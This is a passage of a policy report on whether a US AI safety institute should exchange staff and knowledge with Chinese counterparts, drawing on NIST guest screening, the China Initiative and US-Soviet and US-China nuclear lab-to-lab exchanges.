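- Its sponsor is in a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another that the secretary of state names), or the sponsor or programme is on a Defense Department list.

A Chinese scholarship that only pays a student's living costs would not meet the first part, though a researcher might have to disclose it. It would become malign if the contract required the student to recruit classmates. A British tester whose own government paid her salary during a secondment to CAISI would meet neither part. The act also forbids agencies to discriminate by race, ethnicity or national origin when they carry out these rules.

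Recent rules again target institutions. The defence bill for fiscal 2025 stopped the Defense Department from funding universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, announced that its money could not support research with organisations on certain government restricted-party lists. Chinese organisations feature heavily on these lists, and the ban was due to start in fiscal 2027, according to Hsiao (2026), *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*.

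In *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), the law firm Steptoe advised universities to review even senior researchers' outside activities, because a mistake could bring a fraud claim under the False Claims Act. By December the NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals on grants, but McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that research groups were still asking it to revise its security policies.

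### How NIST screened its guests before 2026

NIST depends heavily on guest researchers, whom it calls associates. It worked with about 800 foreign associates a year between 2013 and 2023, according to *Strengthening Disclosure Requirements and Assessing Training Could Improve Research Security* (2023), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. Foreign associates can include employees of foreign governments, so a tester on loan from the British institute would probably count as one.

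Federal disclosure rules did not expressly cover these guests, so NIST wrote its own. A security team checks each foreign guest's funding, affiliations and planned work before the visit and every year afterwards, using public sources and an intelligence database. A NIST employee also sponsors each guest and must limit what the guest can see. American guests had to disclose much less. GAO considered this a gap because Americans can have troubling foreign ties too. NIST told GAO it would start using the fuller form for American guests in September 2024.

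In fiscal years 2020 to 2022, NIST reviewed about 1,900 foreign guests and rejected two, both of whom had worrying ties to foreign governments. It rated another ten, all Chinese citizens, as medium or high risk. A further check of the intelligence database found nothing concerning about any of the ten, but NIST still took precautions, most often extra security training for the staff around them.

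It is hard to say what this screening achieved. Two rejections in 1,900 could mean that few guests were dangerous, that the checks deterred dangerous people from applying, or that the checks missed them. GAO did not report how many guests later turned out to have taken something.

NIST also judged other requests from countries of concern case by case. Over ten years it accepted 123 of 125 requests to calibrate instruments. In fiscal 2022 it refused one from a Chinese institute whose tool had possible military uses in an area where the United States was ahead. It approved nine of eleven virtual meetings. In February 2020 it let an employee visit China's national metrology institute, at that institute's expense, to learn how the two countries' calibration services compared.

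That visit is a close precedent for CAISI and a Chinese institute comparing how they test AI models. NIST could weigh the benefit of the trip against the risk and approve it. Under H.R. 9363, CAISI's director would not be allowed to make that judgement, however harmless the subject.

NIST updated its approach in November 2025. *Safeguarding International Science* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers a chart for rating the technology, the organisation and the individual as low, medium or high risk. Current work with a university in a country of concern is a high-risk sign, and past work is a medium-risk sign. The chart does not include nationality. A British scientist with a post at Tsinghua would therefore look riskier than a Chinese citizen who had spent her whole career in Canada. But most Chinese scientists have studied in China, so a test based on affiliation will still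 flag many of them.

For CAISI, the technology's rating may matter as much as the visitor's. Technology that foreign adversaries are known to target, or that has near-term military uses, is a sign of high risk regardless of who the visitor is. Work on AI cyberattacks would probably qualify, and a reviewer might then restrict an allied tester's access to the tests she came to help with.

### The limits of early 2026

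Two months later NIST began to treat nationality itself as a risk. According to Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026), foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would get two years of access, with a possible third. The acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement personally. To hire a foreign researcher, laboratory leaders would have to show that no qualified American was available.

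NIST gave most of its staff nothing in writing, so the details come mainly from anonymous employees. They described three rounds of reviews of guest researchers already at NIST.

| Risk group | Countries | Review due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High | China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and, in one account, Cuba and North Korea | 31 March |
| Medium | Not listed | 30 September |
| Low | Includes the G7 and the Five Eyes intelligence partners | 31 December |

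At least as of 2023, NIST already refused citizens of Iran, Cuba and North Korea unless they had green cards, so the first round would have mostly affected Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan researchers.

One government official estimated that NIST had about 500 international guest researchers, at least half of them probably students or postdocs. The limit on how long they could stay counted time they had already spent there and seemed to apply even to green-card holders, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). A science doctorate usually takes five years or more, so few foreign students could have finished one at NIST, whichever country they came from.

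A separate rule kept foreign guests out of the laboratory on weekends and federal holidays and after 7 p.m. unless a federal employee escorted them, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Representatives press NIST for answers on limits to international researchers* (2026).

NIST gave its reasons in a statement on 17 February. It said it had not finalised the new criteria, which would ensure that foreign guests served its mission, added value and posed as little risk as possible. It also said it intended the programme for "short-term collaborations" (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2026), although some guests had been there for ten years or more. NIST gave no example in the statement of a guest who had stolen research. Rep. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, had made a broader case at a hearing shortly before the changes, warning that America risked "educating our competitors" and sending them back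 to China.

Staff were furious. One researcher told Physics Today that some group leaders were losing eight or more people. Another said managers had advised bringing in an American, having a foreign colleague train them, and then getting rid of the foreigner. A third expected a colleague's experiment, built over several years, to sit idle or be taken apart for spare parts.

Reps. Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney told NIST to stop until lawmakers had considered whether the changes were necessary. Their letter, released by the House Science Committee Democrats (2026), noted that foreign-born experts made up more than half of American doctorate holders in computer and mathematical sciences in 2021. NIST missed their deadline for a reply.

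Burkhardt finally wrote to researchers on 6 March, telling them there was "no explicit ban" on any nationality and no fixed limit on how long a guest could stay. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that NIST stopped shortening agreements but did not restore the ones it had already cut short. Some foreign researchers were leaving anyway, though nobody has published a count. The head of a quantum computing company that used NIST's facilities said the company would leave Colorado.

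Arvind Raman may be the most important person here for CAISI because, as NIST's director and CAISI's acting head, he now has a large say in whom both admit. At his confirmation hearing on 5 March, senators asked him about reports that NIST had tried to remove over 500 foreign researchers. Raman, who came to the United States from India, replied that he knew of no such policy and wanted both the best talent and proper safeguards.

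A six-month secondment from London would have fitted easily within the proposed limits. But it would have needed the director's personal approval, and the visitor would have needed an escort to check on an overnight test. The limits would have hurt longer exchanges more. Burkhardt also warned by email that NIST was still reviewing its security rules, so a partner could not be sure its tester would be able to finish the job.

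Other parts of the government have since differed in their approach to foreign researchers. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reports that an August White House strategy called for attracting and keeping top foreign talent in fields important to national security, a change from the previous year's security strategy. Two weeks later Berkeley Lab, an Energy Department laboratory in California, began collecting information on every foreign visitor. It had previously done so only for visitors from sensitive countries. Those from countries not considered sensitive still don't need the department's approval, so the laboratory knows who is coming without delaying them much.

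### Three proven transfers

Screening addresses a real problem. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of illegally exporting technical data from an Air Force project on plasma devices for steering drones. He had let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with restricted data, and had taken some of it on a trip to China. He received a four-year prison sentence. Giving the students access was illegal even though it happened in Tennessee, on much the same principle as a deemed export.

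Jonathan Soong worked for a contractor that distributed flight software from NASA's Ames Research Center. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to sending one of the programs, which the US Army owned, to Beihang University in Beijing through an intermediary. Beihang is one of the Seven Sons of National Defence and was on the Entity List. A court sentenced him to 20 months in prison.

In the third case, Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple, worked for about ten years in the research institute of Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, a nonprofit that receives federal research money. They secretly started a company in China to sell a method developed at the hospital for isolating particles that cells release. Both pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets, and each went to prison for about two and a half years.

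Roth was a senior American professor, Soong was a contractor's employee, and the couple were long-serving staff, so none of the four was a short-term guest from a foreign government's laboratory. Limiting foreign visitors' stays would not have stopped Roth or Soong, but tighter control over who could see the data and what left the building might have stopped both. The Ohio case is better evidence for disclosure rules, because the couple had hidden their company from their employer.

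### The China Initiative and its aftermath

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Three years later, reporters at MIT Technology Review built a database of its cases and found 77, with 148 defendants, about 88% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 40 defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted, partly because many were abroad, out of the courts' reach, and other cases were still pending.

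In 23 of the 77 cases, prosecutors mainly accused researchers of hiding ties to China, not of stealing anything. Some cases ended in convictions, including that of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, an American who had lied about his part in a Chinese talent programme. Others failed. In 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, whom prosecutors had accused of hiding a job at a Beijing university to get around the Wolf Amendment. The Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022 and closed the initiative a month later. It said that it had found no bias in the prosecutions but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

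Many scientists lost their jobs without being prosecuted. From 2018 on, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, questioned universities about 246 scientists, mostly over undisclosed ties to China. Of these, 103 had lost their jobs by 2023, according to figures the agency gave the journal Science. The NIH said it had confirmed serious violations in most cases. But failing to disclose a contract does not prove that a scientist passed on anything valuable.

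Researchers have tried to measure the wider effects in three ways.

Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities, mostly in early 2022. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), they reported that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. But the most worried scientists may have been the most likely to respond, and there was no earlier survey to compare the answers with. Many of those who had thought about leaving may also have stayed.

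A scientist whose papers list an American university one year and a Chinese one the next has probably changed jobs. A Stanford research centre used such publication records to count 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose by 75% after the initiative began in 2018, and about two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China. But departures were already rising before 2018, and addresses on papers don't show why the scientists moved.

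The third approach compares similar scientists over time. In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues found that during the NIH investigations, American life scientists who had written papers with collaborators in China became less productive than those who had worked with collaborators in other countries. The difference was larger when paper quality was taken into account. This is the strongest design of the three, because general changes in science funding should have affected both groups.

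Chinese research also suffered. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, found that the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers with previous American co-authors fell after the China Initiative began. The effect was stronger for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans led. A supporter of exclusion could reasonably count this as a success, since slowing a rival's science may be worth some loss at home. But the effect was on science in general, and it is not evidence that prosecutors stopped any particular theft.

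None of these studies can separate the initiative's effects from those of other events at the time. The NIH investigations, the trade war, new visa restrictions and hostility towards Asian Americans all overlapped with it. So did the pandemic, which closed China's borders and would have disrupted joint work with China more than with most of Europe. Chinese universities were also offering better pay and laboratories. The studies show fairly convincingly that Chinese American scientists were afraid and that collaboration suffered, but they can't show how much of the damage a more careful programme would have avoided, and they don't measure the thefts that prosecution may have deterred.

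### Why a rule about institutes can affect individuals

AI research in the United States relies heavily on people who trained in China. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, looked at researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had a first degree from China and 37% from the United States. The figures are four years old and measure where people studied, not their citizenship.

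Most leading Chinese AI researchers seem to stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed 100 of them who were at American institutions in 2019 and reported in 2025 that 87 still were. McCormick's worry about training competitors therefore applies to a small share of this group, although a few very good returnees could matter a lot to a Chinese company.

CAISI and the allied institutes that might send it staff would recruit from the same pool. H.R. 9363 does not exclude people for having been born or educated in China. But a researcher with a degree from Tsinghua may well have former classmates at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The bill does not define when an ordinary conversation with them becomes collaboration with an excluded institute, so a manager could hire someone else to avoid the question.

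Institutions have excluded more people than the rules required before. NASA's Ames centre turned away Chinese astronomers, and IEEE removed Huawei's reviewers. In each case, officials or lawyers faced a penalty for including someone the rules barred but none for excluding someone the rules allowed. Someone at CAISI who approved visitors would have the same incentive.

Congress could reduce this effect by stating that the exception does not apply to a person's nationality, ancestry or past education. The CHIPS and Science Act has a similar protection, but it might not cover talent exchanges because H.R. 9363 does not connect them to that act's research-security rules. General civil-rights law would still apply to hiring, though it would give less protection to a foreign institute's employee who was never invited.

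CAISI would still need to check individuals. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that American AI companies can keep recruiting the best foreign researchers if they vet people according to risk. For a short secondment, that could mean checking who pays the visitor and giving her only the files her project needs. CAISI should not rely on federal disclosure forms alone, because the disclosure rules may not cover short-term ties, as the research-data company Digital Science reported in October 2026.

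## Nuclear laboratories: technical exchange with the Soviet Union, Russia and China

From 1988, American nuclear weapons laboratories worked on verification and safety with Soviet, Russian and Chinese laboratories, even though nuclear weapons scientists have better reasons than almost anyone to avoid a rival's specialists. Their governments approved the work, and the laboratories did not exchange weapon designs. The work with China collapsed in 1999 amid charges of espionage, which makes it a useful precedent for any technical contact between CAISI and a Chinese institute.

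### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It was still unratified in 1987 because Washington and Moscow disagreed about how to check compliance. Distant seismometers can detect a test, but the strength of the signal depends on the ground as well as the bomb. An analyst who applied figures from Nevada to Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, where the ground carries seismic waves better, could mistake a legal test for an illegal one.

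The United States preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock. Electrical pulses measure how quickly the cable shortens, from which engineers can calculate the size of the explosion. The drawback is that a foreign team must work a few metres from a live weapon.

In 1988 the two governments agreed to hold the Joint Verification Experiment, a trial of both methods on the same two explosions, one at each country's test site. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, it gave scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together. Photographs in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of measuring equipment that the US Air Force prepared for the flight to the Soviet site. The first explosion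 took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

President Reagan said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). He was promoting his own side's method, so the governments' later agreement is better evidence. They settled on detailed verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. The rules let the host country fit devices to stop the cable from picking up signals that might reveal details of the bomb's design.

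The experiment worked because both sides needed to know only the size of the explosion, which they could measure without knowing how the bomb worked. CAISI and DeepSeek have not publicly run a similar joint test to settle their disagreement over V4 Pro.

### Securing Russia's nuclear material

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its weapons laboratories lost much of their funding but still held huge stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. American officials worried that unpaid guards would sell some of this material, or that weapons scientists would go to work for another government.

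Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, first visited the two main Russian weapons institutes in 1992. In the exchange that followed, the scientists started with basic research, including fusion experiments powered by explosives, and then moved on to protecting nuclear material. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that basic science built the trust they needed for more sensitive subjects.

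The Americans supplied radiation detectors, cameras, seals and accounting software, and paid for much of the work. Neither side shared its warhead designs, and Russia kept American teams out of many buildings in its weapons complex. According to the GAO, by February 2001 the United States had installed complete or partial security systems for 192 of the 603 tonnes of Russian material that it considered at risk of theft. Much of the rest was in places the Americans could not enter. Secrecy slowed the work most at these sites, where a theft might have done the most harm.

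Cooperation continued for over two decades, until Russia ended most of it in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* credits the improvement in nuclear security to both joint and independent efforts, so Russia might have secured some of its nuclear material without American help.

The two countries also had to deal with different secrecy rules. In the early 1990s, specialists from all five recognised nuclear powers met at the United Nations in New York to discuss weapons technology. An American participant, writing for the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, recalls that each expert carefully followed his own country's rules, but these differed, so one expert could speak freely about something that another had to keep secret.

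### Whether to share warhead locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A government has a selfish reason to want such locks on its rival's weapons, since a rogue officer or a thief might use an unlocked weapon against it. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear of the idea.

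Sharing the lock itself is much harder. Designers build it deep into the warhead so that a thief cannot easily remove it, and explaining how to install it could reveal how the warhead works. An enemy who understood the lock might also find a way to bypass it or to disable American weapons. The recipient might have to reveal its own warhead design to get useful advice, and could suspect that foreign hardware contained a hidden off switch. A government that trusted its locks might also spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire.

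China asked for help with these locks in the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, was visiting China's Lop Nur test site as a private citizen, and he took the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted, according to Hecker.

The officials' legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids helping non-nuclear states build weapons, but it counts China as a nuclear state because China tested its first bomb in 1964. American secrecy law was probably a stronger obstacle, since it tightly restricts sharing weapon design data with any foreign government.

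The refusal did not make Chinese weapons safer. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China's warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the conventional explosive at a single point. They also thought Russia might by then have helped China with locks.

The United States gave Russia more help. In December 1994 the two countries agreed to exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security. The United States also gave Russia armoured blankets and safer railway wagons for moving warheads. Such equipment protects a warhead from the outside, so neither country has to reveal its warhead designs to the other.

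### The exchange with China

In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts between the American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) and their Chinese counterparts. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997.

A group of officials from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and the White House had to approve every subject. They allowed work on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, monitoring technology, atmospheric science and verifying a nuclear test ban, and later added export controls. The programme was small, and *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) puts it at the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. Each country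 paid its own costs.

Counterintelligence officers checked the Chinese visitors' backgrounds and questioned American travellers when they returned. American delegations stayed together, booked their own hotels, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. At Livermore and the other laboratories, the only classified area Chinese visitors could enter was the director's office, which was allowed for reasons of protocol.

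The largest project was a July 1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to protect nuclear material in a vault. China provided the room, the material and instruments for measuring it, and the Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The scientists also published a guide in Chinese and English.

An earlier workshop, in August 1997, covered how scientists can help their governments control nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend, and China issued new nuclear export rules the same week. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, reports that the US embassy valued the workshop as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work. Prindle managed Sandia's China projects, so she had an interest in their success, but the embassy's reason for valuing the workshop is plausible.

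China withheld information too. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both countries analyse seismic signals from mining explosions to help monitors tell such blasts from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined, fearing that outsiders could combine this otherwise harmless data with what they already knew to work out the size of its past tests.

Hecker thought the American controls were too tight. He had hoped to start with basic science, as in Russia, but officials limited the programme to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards. As a result, Los Alamos lost touch with many of the Chinese weapons scientists it knew. The controls may have limited American insight into China's programme, but they also made the exchange much easier to defend against the accusations that followed.

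### What the Cox Report alleged

In June 1998 the House of Representatives created a committee under Rep. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the inquiry expanded to the weapons laboratories. The committee's public report, released in May 1999, accused China of stealing design information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, a compact warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles.

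The House Select Committee (1999) accepted that China would struggle to make an exact copy of the W-88, but judged that it could build small modern warheads from the stolen information. The committee also claimed that the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own". Rep. John Spratt, a committee member, called that claim "a reach", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999).

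Johnston and colleagues found little public evidence for the broader claims. The claim that China had copied the W-88 was based on a document that a Chinese informant gave the CIA in 1995. The report did not trace any Chinese weapon to American designs or separate stolen information from what China had discovered itself or read in public sources. Johnston and colleagues also considered it extremely unlikely that China could use stolen information to field a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests, which it had stopped in 1996.

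But US intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, in an assessment that a group of outside experts reviewed (CIA, *Introductory Note from the Review Panel*, 1999). The information probably sped up China's work, though the agencies thought China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that "we can't determine how much they got" from espionage.

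The losses had several alleged or proven sources, and most came before the exchange.

| Information | When it leaked | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| W-70 neutron bomb design | Late 1970s | Alleged theft from Livermore |
| W-88 design | 1984–1992 | China had classified details, source unproven |
| Laser research related to nuclear weapons | 1985 | Peter Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, admitted telling Chinese scientists during a trip to China |
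| Four other warheads | Before 1995 | Alleged theft, source unproven |
| Advice after failed satellite launches | 1990s | The companies Loral and Hughes paid $14 million and $32 million over export violations |

The dates for the W-88 and the four other warheads come from an encyclopedia article, *Cox Report*. Nobody has publicly traced a loss of information to the workshops and joint projects that began in 1996. Earlier, looser contacts have a worse record, as Peter Lee's case shows. Chinese weapons scientists visited Los Alamos in 1988, during the years when the W-88 information allegedly leaked, although no evidence connects the visit to the leak.

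The best-known suspect was another Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, whom the laboratory fired in March 1999. Prosecutors charged him with moving restricted files to an insecure computer, but not with giving them to China. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious.

The exchange also exposed American working methods, a less obvious harm than the theft of designs. Hecker believes that China cared less about particular American secrets than about how the laboratories trained scientists, ran experiments and checked computer models. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. Counterintelligence officers can do little to stop visitors from picking up such tacit knowledge. Hecker still thinks cooperation was right, but a supporter of exclusion could use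 his account to argue against it.

### What ended, and what survived

China began cancelling joint activities in February 1999, after the Cox committee's main conclusions became public. American agencies and Congress also discouraged contact. Both governments later showed interest in starting again, but a Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". The Bush administration would agree only that it had been legal.

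Civilian nuclear cooperation recovered better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities that held large amounts of radioactive material. They also cooperated on a nuclear security training centre, which opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes some of these improvements reached China's weapons facilities, but Americans no longer had access to check.

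The United States had learned a good deal from that access. Information about the rock and the depth of China's test tunnels later helped it estimate the size of Chinese explosions more precisely, according to the AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. China continued working with Russia's weapons laboratories until at least 2020, and has since caught up with the United States in much of the technology for maintaining warheads without testing them. Ending the exchange did not prevent this, though nobody can say whether continuing it would have helped China advance faster.

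### What the nuclear laboratories had that AI institutes lack

The National Academies, in advice on scientific cooperation with Russia, recommend that governments agree on the subjects in advance and at a high level. Governments mostly did this for the nuclear exchanges, and the subjects were narrow enough for a scientist to recognise when a conversation had gone beyond them. Washington proposed "testing advanced models" as a subject for its 2026 talks with Beijing. This is far broader, since it includes attacks on safeguards as well as grading methods.

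The American weapons scientists also held security clearances and worked under secrecy rules that their government had refined over decades. Some of CAISI's staff presumably have clearances too, since the centre's mandate covers national security. But much of the sensitive information about AI models belongs to companies, and a tester with a clearance may still not know which of a company's findings would help an attacker.

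In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which made the exchange fair and easy to explain at home. An exchange of AI models would be lopsided, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and the United States can already test them. Comparing methods would be fairer, but CAISI has no single Chinese counterpart, whereas the weapons laboratories had an obvious one.

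It also helped that contractors ran the American weapons laboratories, because their staff could meet Chinese colleagues as scientists and leave diplomacy to officials. In 1994 the physicist Yang Fujia, who had arranged many of the early contacts, advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". CAISI belongs to a government department, so Beijing would probably treat a visit by its staff as official business.

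Political support was the weakest part of the China exchange. The State Department had approved the exchange, but Congress had not, and a hostile congressional report led to its end. The AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 also rest on executive decisions, and H.R. 9363 would not give CAISI's staff congressional backing to take part in them.

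## Which AI safety knowledge could be shared with a rival

The nuclear exchanges worked best on narrow subjects that both governments had approved in advance. AI safety has no agreed list of such subjects. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked for candidates in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and found two of four broad areas fairly suitable. Supporters of exclusion doubt that anyone can separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge so neatly, while critics reply that a complete ban gives up too much.

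### The case for exclusion

Tests for dangerous capabilities can help someone build those capabilities. A developer could use a test of cyberattack skills to train a model as well as to score it, according to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Elicitation methods, which are ways of drawing out a model's abilities, can improve a model directly. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raises its test scores, and some developers have built this instruction into their reasoning models.

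But many tests are public, and Chinese laboratories already use them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes how the Shanghai AI Laboratory measured models' knowledge of hazardous biology with WMDP, a public question set. Supporters can answer that developers keep the most dangerous tests to themselves. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, separates public tests from private ones about procedures directly related to harmful biological agents. This is a good reason to guard the private tests, but not to avoid discussing the public ones.

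Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques themselves eventually, but RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a six-month delay would be large compared with that gap.

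Another worry is that visiting staff will take home practical knowledge. Critics point out that such knowledge already travels in both directions through companies and universities. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced AI research worldwide. But Bucknall and colleagues note that ventures like this significantly boosted China's technology industry, which is what supporters of exclusion fear. This is a strong argument against a six-month secondment but a much weaker one against a video call about grading methods.

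Companies may also withhold data from CAISI if they think a rival could see it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) raised this concern about sharing with the Network's own members, so it applies even more to China. An institute that cannot compel disclosure might not know what to ask for. Companies can choose how much to reveal, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). A cautious company might give testers only a model's standing instructions and the tools it may use, while a more trusting one might explain the design of the software that turns the model into an agent.

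A ban only on sharing company material would be hard for a company to check, because it cannot hear what testers say in meetings, and a tester's sense of where models fail comes partly from confidential work. A complete ban on contact with a rival would be easier for an outsider to check, but it is only a guess that companies would insist on one. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus alongside people from Huawei and CAICT, so these companies evidently accept some contact.

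Supporters also argue that an institute in an authoritarian state cannot be independent of the state's security services. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese institute could hardly refuse to pass on what CAISI had told it. It may also define safety differently. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) report in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that CAICT's safety benchmark covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty.

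The Chinese institute is not independent of its government, so CAISI should assume that the Chinese army will read whatever it shares. That would rule out sharing unpublished attacks on safeguards, but not a definition of an AI incident. CAISI is hardly independent of its own government either, since it runs classified evaluations and has a mandate to promote American AI, although an American company that objected to its government's conduct could at least go to court. Government ties have not always prevented cooperation, since American weapons laboratories worked with Chinese partners who designed bombs.

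Finally, a ban on four states is easier to follow than a separate judgement about each exchange. Thurnherr sorts information into three groups: what the British and American institutes should share with the Network by default, what they should consider case by case, and what they should normally withhold. Detailed evaluation methods fall into the case-by-case group, so an official would have to assess each one. Thurnherr also expects the scheme to need frequent revision, and CAISI has few people to spare for this work.

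Even with a ban, someone must decide whether a conference talk counts as sharing. Staff who fear a mistake also tend to exclude too much, as NASA and IEEE did. Supporters of a ban can fairly argue that an institute can reverse a mistaken refusal but cannot take back a leaked test. That justifies a strict default, though a short list of exceptions would be almost as easy to follow as a total ban.

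### The case against exclusion

The main argument for contact is that accidents cross borders. If a Chinese company releases an open-weight model with weak safeguards, anyone in America can download it, and the company cannot recall it. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts also saw room for cooperation on common weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

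However, helping a rival with safety could backfire. RAND compares it to fitting better brakes, which may encourage the driver to go faster. China might put a more reliable AI system into weapons in which it would not otherwise have used AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal model of competition between states, finds that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, such reactions can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making a technology safer. Chinese companies already release powerful models to the public, so they probably have less room to react this way, at least with those models.

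A competitor under pressure may also take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They became more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so, even when they faced a substantial risk. But staying outside a network of testers would barely change China's position in the real race, so the experiment is more relevant to chip controls than to CAISI.

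Critics also warn that excluded states will write rival standards. Wong and Fedasiuk worry that Chinese rules will spread with cheap Chinese models and make it more expensive for American companies to sell abroad. Yet China began its governance initiatives in 2023, before Congress had drafted any of these exclusion clauses, so exclusion can't be their main cause. A seat in the Network might give Beijing another place to promote its rules. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part in multilateral bodies, and it can do that without inviting China into private tests. Their argument counts mainly against a rule that would keep CAISI's staff away from open meetings.

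Contact can also give insight into a rival's systems, as former American officials argued in July 2026. Chow reported that one of them, Jeannette Chu, who had handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials know that Americans think this way, so they have good reason to say little and gather insight of their own. But some useful information is not secret. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting. American officials designing a similar scheme could ask their Chinese counterparts what had worked.

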